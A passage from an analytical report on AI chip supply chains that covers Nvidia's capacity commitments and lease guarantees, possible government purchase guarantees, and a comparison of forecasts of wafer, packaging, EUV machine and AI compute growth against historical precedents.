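| Contracts with AI cloud companies | $36 billion | Typically six years | Nvidia pays for capacity that nobody else rents; the cloud company can withdraw it and sell it to others |
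| Guarantee of OpenAI's leases in Ohio | Up to $105 billion | 20-year leases, the first expected to begin in fiscal 2029 | Nvidia pays after certain defaults; the guarantee ends if OpenAI gets a satisfactory credit rating |

The contracts guarantee the cloud companies a minimum income, much as feed-in tariffs did for owners of solar panels. In return, the cloud companies buy Nvidia's systems. The Ohio site will also use almost only Nvidia's equipment.

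### The case that AI demand is now guaranteed

Nvidia has taken over part of the risk that its suppliers would otherwise bear. In the first half of its 2027 fiscal year, it took a $0.4 billion charge for excess stock and purchase obligations on its H200 chip after demand for the chip fell. The sum is tiny for Nvidia, but the buyer bore the loss, as in the war.

Nvidia also pays for factories before they produce anything, which is closer to a Defense Plant Corporation lease than to an ordinary order. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) reports that the new deals cover packaging, chip testing, optical parts and substrates, the small circuit boards beneath packaged chips. Kinsus, a Taiwanese substrate maker, plans to expand the capacity it reserves for Nvidia by more than 3.5x by the third quarter of 2028. Nvidia's October agreements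 with six suppliers included a 2.5x rise in substrate capacity over three years, or about 1.36x a year. Neither announcement gave the starting capacity.

Nvidia has also got more capacity by committing early, which shows that TSMC responds to firm commitments. Patel says Nvidia offered TSMC non-cancellable orders well before Google or Amazon did, and it may also have paid deposits. By SemiAnalysis's figures, Nvidia is on course to get more than 70% of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2027.

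Other parts of the supply chain also have orders years ahead. By early 2025, TSMC's Arizona capacity was sold out through 2027. Some of ASML's customers already want to place orders for 2030 (Shilov, 2026, *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*). A company that expects to wait years for a machine has a strong reason to follow through on its order.

### The case that it is not

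Nvidia's commitments do not last as long as the factories they are meant to pay for. Of the $279 billion committed as of July, only $12 billion fell due after January 2029. A leading-edge fab ordered in July would open between mid-2028 and mid-2030, so the commitments would cover at most its first few months, and the chipmaker would need many more years to earn back the cost. In the war, the government paid for the plant, so it made little difference to a company whether the orders lasted five years or two.

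Nvidia would also have to cover any losses with money from the same market whose collapse caused them. Its July commitments to suppliers, cloud companies and others, together with the Ohio guarantee it signed in August, came to about $530 billion, or 2.3 times its shareholders' equity. If AI companies earned less than they expected, Nvidia's sales would fall at the same time as it had to pay suppliers for unwanted parts and cover its customers' rent. By contrast, the US Treasury could pay for bombers without relying on a market for them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* reports that even Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until recently, had apparently begun to question whether the strategy was sustainable.

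AI chips have few buyers, and some are short of money. Large cloud companies brought in 55% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July. Nvidia expects them to finance their own sites, but says AI developers and smaller cloud companies cannot yet get investment-grade financing. It has announced plans with Apollo, BlackRock and other investors to raise more than $500 billion of outside capital for AI infrastructure, but as of August these were only memorandums of understanding.

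AI developers' credit can change quickly, according to Patel. He said other companies refused to sign computing deals with OpenAI for about four months because it didn't have the money. They became willing once it had raised enough, and by March it had announced $110 billion of new funding. He said Anthropic signed up for less computing than it thought it could pay for, because it feared bankruptcy if revenue grew more slowly than expected. When revenue grew faster than expected, it had to look for capacity from providers it would once have avoided.

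Suppliers discount what customers tell them. TSMC's Wei told analysts that he marks down the total of his customers' forecasts, and Patel says TSMC would rather allocate wafers to server processors than to AI chips because it expects steadier growth there. Google gave TSMC reason to be careful in the third quarter of 2025, when it raised its TPU orders several times within six weeks and had to explain the sudden change. Many data centres could also use either Nvidia's chips or Google's, so two designers may be ordering wafers for the same building. This would inflate orders much as duplicate orders did in 1974.

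Patel said that companies further down the supply chain keep calling his firm's forecasts too high. When a forecast proves right, they say the next year's is too high. Most of them have no contract with an AI company, and a slump would leave them with unused plant of their own, like the small wartime firms that at first kept making civilian goods.

Prices don't make up for the missing guarantee either. High prices led polysilicon makers to build plants during shortages. Memory makers have raised prices steeply too, but Wei promised shareholders in 2026 that TSMC would avoid sudden increases. Patel says ASML has never raised the price of its machines by more than their performance improved. Stable prices help both companies keep their customers, but they reduce the reward for risking an early expansion.

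On balance, the AI industry has strong demand guarantees for the parts of its supply chain that are quickest to build, but much weaker ones for wafer fabs and EUV machines. The table compares the AI industry with the two earlier cases.

| Feature | US war plants | Chinese solar factories | AI chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders pay for new plant | Yes, mostly the government | Partly, through state credit and local subsidies | For some packaging, substrates and testing; mostly not for wafer fabs |
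| Buyer can pay even if the market collapses | Yes | No | Probably the largest cloud companies, but not the AI developers |
| Orders cover the life of the plant | Not needed, as the government owned it | No | No |
| Officials can take materials from other uses | Yes | No | No, designers have to outbid other buyers |
| New firms can enter quickly | Yes, by conversion | Yes | In packaging, but hardly at all in leading-edge wafers or EUV |

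### What a government guarantee could speed up

A government could extend the commitments beyond 2029, when private ones almost run out. It could promise to buy a minimum number of leading-edge wafers from TSMC, Samsung or Intel for ten years, or to cover part of the cost of a fab that sits empty. Existing subsidies, such as the US grant of up to $6.6 billion for TSMC's Arizona fabs (about a tenth of their original cost), make fabs cheaper, but TSMC still loses money if the wafers don't sell.

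A guarantee would probably do the most good at ASML and its suppliers, because they are cautious and their products cost little compared with AI data centres. A government could promise to buy 50 extra EUV machines a year for five years if nobody else wanted them. At $350 million each, it would pay at most $87.5 billion, less than a quarter of Nvidia's supply commitments, and it would pay nothing if demand held up. Cloud companies could make the same promise, but each would bear the cost while its rivals shared the benefit.

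The promise would let Zeiss and other suppliers hire and train people before orders arrived, but it would not shorten the training. American aircraft makers had nearly unlimited government backing from late 1940, but in 1942 they were still short of machine tools, aluminium and experienced managers. Managers also had to spend time dealing with the officials who supervised government-funded work. The same backing would not speed up polishing an EUV mirror or bringing a new fab to a good yield.

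Governments could also ration wafers, as wartime officials rationed aluminium, and move more of them from phones and PCs to AI chips. That would work within months because it needs no new plants. But the gain would come only once, and AI companies are already getting many of those wafers by outbidding other buyers. The US government would have less control than it had over American factories in 1942, since TSMC makes most of its advanced wafers in Taiwan and ASML assembles its machines in the Netherlands.

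Arguments over the terms could also delay a guarantee, as disputes over profits and taxes delayed aircraft contracts in the summer of 1940. If governments and chipmakers agreed on a guarantee in 2027, it would add few leading-edge wafers before 2029 or 2030.

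## What AI compute forecasts assume about chip supply

Anyone who forecasts AI computing power has to make an assumption about how fast chipmakers and their suppliers can expand. Most forecasters start from the measured trend. Epoch AI fitted a curve to the number of H100-equivalents sold each quarter and found that it had grown 3.3x a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7x to 4.1x.

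Growth has slowed from roughly 6x in 2023 to about 2.5x a year since 2024, according to an October 2026 estimate by Epoch AI. One year at 6x followed by two at 2.5x averages about 3.3x a year, so the two estimates agree. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips ship in volume.

Much of the 2023 surge in AI computing power came from a better chip. By Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia sold about 174,000 AI chips in the last quarter of 2022 and 466,000 a year later, or 2.7x as many. Their total computing power rose 5.8x, because most buyers had switched from the A100 to the H100, which does about three times as much work on a die of nearly the same size. The next generation gained much less per unit of silicon, because a B200 has the computing power of 2.5 H100s but uses about twice the area.

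Measured growth also depends on the unit. Capacity in H100-equivalents grew 2.6x in the year to November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6x, on an index that also counts memory and communication between chips. Designers can therefore make chips more useful for some work without using more wafers.

### How much came from new wafer capacity

Forecasts that split growth in AI compute into wafer capacity, AI's share of wafers, performance per wafer and yield assume that fabs are full. TSMC's fabs were not full in early 2024, so the calculation for 2025 also needs a factor for the share of capacity in use.

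| Quantity | 2024 | 2025 | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power sold, January to September (H100-equivalents) | 3.4 million | 9.7 million | 2.84x |
| Wafers made at 3 to 5 nm | 2.50 million | 3.83 million | 1.53x |
| – from new capacity | – | – | 1.25x |
| – from fuller use of fabs | – | – | 1.23x |
| AI's share of those wafers | 7.1% | about 10% | 1.41x |
| Performance per wafer and yield | – | – | 1.31x |

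1.25 × 1.23 × 1.41 × 1.31 = 2.84

The first row adds up Epoch AI's estimates for each type of chip, and the wafer counts and AI shares come from Epoch AI's component data. The capacity figure is the average growth that TSMC gives for its 3- and 5-nanometre processes. The last factor is what remains after accounting for the others, so it includes their errors and combines yield with performance. Even so, its value of 1.31x is close to the 1.35x a year that Dean assumed for performance alone.

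New wafer capacity accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in computing power, measured in doublings. If AI's share and fab utilization had stayed the same, computing power would have grown about 1.6x instead of 2.8x. If capacity has grown 1.25x a year since 2022, new fabs account for a slightly smaller share of the growth over that whole period.

The increase in fab utilization may be overstated, because Epoch AI estimates wafer counts from TSMC's revenue, so a price rise would look like extra wafers. AI's share of wafers is also uncertain, but it must have grown, because AI chip designers' spending on logic wafers rose from $3.1 billion to $7.0 billion in 2025, much faster than total wafer output.

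Averaged over each year, CoWoS packaging capacity rose about 2.1x in 2025, and the number of wafers used for AI rose 2.2x. Similar growth rates are expected while packaging limits AI chip production.

### Two forecasts from 2024

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* assumes that AI investment doubles every year, from about $150 billion in 2024 to $8 trillion in 2030. Aschenbrenner compared the chips this would buy with TSMC's leading-edge output in 2024, which he put at about 400,000 wafers a month, including 7-nanometre wafers.

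| Year | AI chips as a share of TSMC's 2024 leading-edge output |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 5–10% |
| 2026 | about 25% |
| 2028 | about 100% |
| 2030 | about 400% |

AI's demand for wafers therefore doubles each year, but TSMC would not have to grow nearly as fast, because AI starts with a small share of its output. If all other chips needed as many wafers in 2030 as in 2024, when they used 92% of output, TSMC would need 4.9 times its 2024 capacity, which is growth of 1.30x a year for six years. If AI took every wafer, 1.26x a year would be enough. Aschenbrenner noted that TSMC's revenue had roughly doubled in the previous five years, and that the company would have to expand at least twice as fast.

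His numbers for 2026 have held up well. AI's 3-nanometre orders alone are roughly a quarter of TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre wafers this year, and cloud companies plan to invest $725 billion, well above the $500 billion he forecast. TSMC's plans for 2026 and 2027 also imply growth of 1.3x to 1.5x a year at 5 nanometres and below, at least as fast as he thought necessary. But two years of agreement is weak evidence for his 2030 forecast, because most of the growth he predicted comes later.

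Aschenbrenner also expected electricity to be a bigger constraint than chips, which looks doubtful now that wafers, packaging and memory are all scarce. He was right to worry that TSMC might not expand aggressively enough. At the time, TSMC expected AI demand to grow 50% a year, which he thought was far too low, and its modest spending in 2023 and 2024 contributed to the present shortage.

Epoch AI's 2024 study of whether AI training could keep scaling until 2030 assumed that AI chip production would grow 1.3x to 2x a year, limited by packaging and HBM. Suppliers' plans at the time fell within that range. AI's use of leading-edge wafers grew slightly faster than 2x in 2025, but the range applies to growth over six years, so a later slowdown could easily bring the average back within it.

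### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, published Dean's forecast in April 2025. He expects growth of 1.35x a year from better chips and 1.65x from making more of them, so the total computing power in use would grow about 2.25x a year until the end of 2027.

Dean based the 1.65x on packaging and memory. TSMC planned to expand packaging 1.6x a year through 2026, and SK Hynix projected growth of 1.6x in HBM demand. Dean expected both industries to beat these figures and reach 2x. He then divided by 1.2, because chips would need more complicated packages and taller memory stacks. He thought slow growth in wafer capacity would limit growth in chip production to about 1.25x a year after 2027. He did not include a limit from EUV machines.

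Epoch AI's sales data can be used to check the early years. The 2025 figures assume that fourth-quarter sales equalled third-quarter sales, and the 2026 figures assume growth of 2.5x.

| Year | Produced, Dean (million H100-equivalents) | Sold, Epoch AI | In use at year's end, Dean | Total sold since 2022, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 5 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 6.9 |
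| 2025 | 11 | about 13.5 | 18 | about 20 |
| 2026 | 25 | about 34 | 40 | about 54 |

The early totals are not fully comparable, because Epoch AI counts only Nvidia and Google before 2024. Since then, chip production has exceeded the forecast. The stock was already above 15 million H100-equivalents when Epoch AI published *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, and Google's TPUs alone added 2 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

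Dean's forecast was nearly right about how much chips would improve, but too low on how many would be made. The 2x growth he assumed for packaging matched what TSMC achieved, and the difficulties for which he applied a 1.2x penalty hardly slowed it. Nvidia's new packages had poor yields at first, but a design change had fixed most of the problem by late 2024, according to Epoch AI. HBM sales grew 1.9x in 2025, also close to his 2x before the penalty, although they are measured in dollars.

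Dean's timing for wafers was wrong in the other direction, as they ran short sooner than he expected. He reasoned that AI used at most 3% of TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre lines in 2023 and would need no more than about 40% by 2027, even if production doubled every year. He treated the two processes as one pool, but the 3-nanometre process ran short in 2026, when AI's share of the two together was still about a quarter.

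Epoch AI expects HBM to stay scarce through 2027 and reports that large customers have offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, and even for their EUV machines. Growth could therefore be faster than Dean forecast up to 2026 and slower afterwards.

The AI Futures Project has since lowered its forecast of AI computing in 2030. Its April 2025 model reached 435 GW, and a draft of the Europe 2031 scenario, EU 2031's *Compute Forecast*, gives the project's newer figure as 300 GW. The cut is larger than it seems because the starting point was also too low. Dean expected 15 GW at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was about 30 GW, although the two may not count the same equipment. Growth from 15 to 435 GW in five years is 2.0x a year, and growth from 30 to 300 GW is 1.6x.

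### The Europe 2031 forecast

The final version of the Europe 2031 forecast (Juijn, van Baarsen, Dada et al., 2026) extends the AI Futures Project's revised figure by one year. It projects that annual growth in AI computing will fall from 3.4x historically and 2.2x now to 1.25x by 2031, mainly because there are too few EUV machines. The total would reach about 373 GW in 2031, an average growth rate of 1.5x a year from 2026.

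Growth looks slower in gigawatts than in H100-equivalents because newer chips do more work per watt. Dean assumed that the power needed per H100-equivalent would fall from 1.3 to 0.55 kilowatts between 2023 and 2027, or by a factor of 1.24 a year. If that continued, growth of 1.5x a year in gigawatts would mean growth of about 1.9x a year in computing power.

Juijn and colleagues compare their forecast with the 780 to 870 GW of AI chips that their assumed 700 EUV machines could make if they made nothing else. Using half of their time, the machines could make 390 to 430 GW, slightly above the forecast. The estimate uses Patel's calculation of machines per gigawatt, so it also depends on his cautious assumption about how many wafers a machine exposes per hour.

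The figure of 700 machines by the end of 2030 already looks low. Reaching it would mean growth of 1.2x a year, and ASML's current plans would give about 760 machines by then and 870 a year later, even if its output stopped growing in 2028. A larger total would raise the ceiling by up to a quarter, and faster machines would raise it further.

The 1.25x figure for 2031 is also weak evidence of a slowdown. The draft describes fitting a logistic curve to the AI Futures Project's forecast, and growth on a logistic curve always slows. The figure follows almost directly from the project's numbers for earlier years, so it is not a separate estimate of what EUV machines allow. The limit on AI's share of machine time is a better argument for a slowdown.

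### Would AI engineers speed up the factories?

Most of these forecasts assume that people will keep designing and building chip factories much as they do now. Dean allowed for AI systems that help design chips in 2027, but thought this would raise the average chip's performance per area only from 2.2 to 2.4 times that of the H100. Others expect much larger effects once AI can do the engineering and robots can do the physical work.

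Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar make the boldest case for rapid growth in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. They begin with AI systems that direct human workers. Better instructions might double output, better management might triple it, and moving office workers into manual jobs might double it again. Together, these changes would raise physical output roughly tenfold, but only once.

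Then robots replace the workers, and factories can make more factories without waiting for people. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast the total could double in two ways. One compares the value of America's factories and machines with what they produce:

doubling time = value of physical capital ÷ value produced per year = $5.4 trillion ÷ $2.6 trillion ≈ 2.1 years

They expect AI managers to cut this by a factor of two to four, to about a year or less. The other method estimates how long a robot takes to earn back its cost. A robot that works three times the hours of a $40,000-a-year worker, at twice the speed, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. At $100,000 per robot, it would pay for itself in five months. But robots would also need new factories, which are expensive to build quickly, and including them lengthens the estimate to between one and two years. Saving on human planning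 and design brings it back to about one year.

The weakest premise is that a dollar of manufacturing output can become a dollar of new factory. Much of the $2.6 trillion is food, medicines and cars, and a new factory also needs electricity, minerals and construction from outside manufacturing. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note and leave out resource limits for simplicity. Their historical precedents are solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which doubled about every two years (1.4x a year). Those are products that customers bought, while the argument depends on factories doubling.

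A 71-sector model of the American economy addresses part of this problem. It tracks what each industry buys from the others and how much equipment it needs, assumes machines replace all workers, and calculates the fastest possible growth with today's techniques. An economy with the ideal mix of industries could grow 1.7x a year, or 2.0x if every plant ran around the clock. But today's economy has far too few makers of machinery and metals for that mix, and energy is slow to expand because power plants need so much equipment.

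The model therefore starts slowly. Machinery and metals output can double within months, but energy output takes 2.4 years to double with plants running day and night, and more than four at normal hours, even if nobody consumes more than they do today and all the extra output is invested. If construction takes half a year and only half of output is invested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years with plants running day and night, and the second takes another 2.3. For comparison, American natural gas production took about a decade to double, according to Aschenbrenner.

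The model assumes that investment is planned perfectly across the whole economy and that full automation is available from the first day. Its more serious weakness for chips is treating all machinery as one product. The sector that can double its output in months includes both farm equipment and lithography machines, but the same factories cannot make both. The model can therefore show that energy would delay an AI-run economy, but not how soon that economy would have more EUV machines.

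An engineer at an American chip factory reached a much lower figure in a forum analysis. The starting point is SEMI's forecast that capacity at 7 nanometres and below will grow 14% a year. If AI could do all digital office work at ten times human speed, the analysis expects growth to be 20% to 30% faster over the next two to three years, which means 17% to 18% a year. The argument is about steps that thinking cannot shorten:

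- Toolmakers take 12 to 18 months to deliver an EUV machine, and their suppliers have to grind, assemble and test parts.
- A wafer can take months to pass through a fab, and engineers have to run real wafers to find out why chips fail. Getting a new process to a good yield has usually taken one to two years.
- Concrete needs about a month to reach full strength, and new equipment has to run for weeks or months to reveal its faults.

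Humanoid robots would change little, on this view, because leading-edge fabs are already automated apart from repairs and maintenance.

These constraints are real, but the 20% to 30% does not follow from them, and the engineer describes it as a guess. A simple calculation gives it some meaning. Suppose that digital work makes up a share p of the time that sets the pace of expansion, and AI does that work ten times as fast:

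speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9p)

A speed-up of 1.2 to 1.3 then means that p is 19% to 26%. If p were 50%, growth would be 1.8 times as fast, rising from 14% a year to about 25%. Nobody has measured p for a chip fab, so the dispute over the next few years is largely about its value.

The 14% baseline is also doubtful because it reflects what chipmakers planned in 2025, when they were unsure of demand, rather than a physical limit. ASML has since planned to raise EUV output by 30% in 2027 without help from advanced AI. The smallest acceleration in Denain and Rivière's comparison of demand shocks was 1.2x, which would raise annual growth from 1.14x to 1.37x. Stronger demand could therefore matter more than faster engineers in the next few years.

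The engineer's short time horizon explains part of the disagreement. Davidson and Hadshar describe a time when robots can do all physical work, including that of toolmakers and their suppliers. The limits the engineer cites on mirrors, wafers and concrete would still apply, but each step could have more workers at once.

### Assumed growth and precedents

The table compares the forecasts' assumptions with the fastest comparable precedents. The assumed growth in wafers and EUV machines is close to what those industries have already achieved. In the AI-run cases, the whole economy would have to sustain a growth rate that one American industry kept up for four years in wartime, while that industry drew machine tools, metal and workers from all the others.

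| Source | What grows | Assumed annual multiplier | Fastest comparable precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Leading-edge wafer capacity, 2024–30 | 1.26x to 1.30x | TSMC's 3 and 5 nm wafers: 1.25x for 3 years, from about 165,000 a month |
| Epoch AI's 2024 study | AI chips made, to 2030 | 1.3x to 2x | CoWoS capacity: 2.1x for 3 years, from 14,500 wafers a month (last year expected) |
| Dean | Packaging and HBM, to 2027 | 2x, or 1.65x after the penalty for difficulty | CoWoS capacity, as above |
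| Dean | AI chips made, after 2027 | 1.25x | TSMC's 3 and 5 nm wafers, as above |
| Juijn and colleagues | EUV machines in use | about 1.2x | EUV machines in use: 1.29x for 5 years, from about 89 |
| Chip-factory engineer | Capacity at 7 nm and below, with AI engineers | 1.17x to 1.18x | TSMC's 3 and 5 nm wafers, as above |
| 71-sector model | All physical capital, once the mix of industries has adjusted | 1.7x to 2.0x | US aircraft plant floor space: 1.9x for 4 years, from 13.1 million sq ft |
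| Davidson and Hadshar | Robots and other physical capital | about 2x | US aircraft plant floor space, as above |
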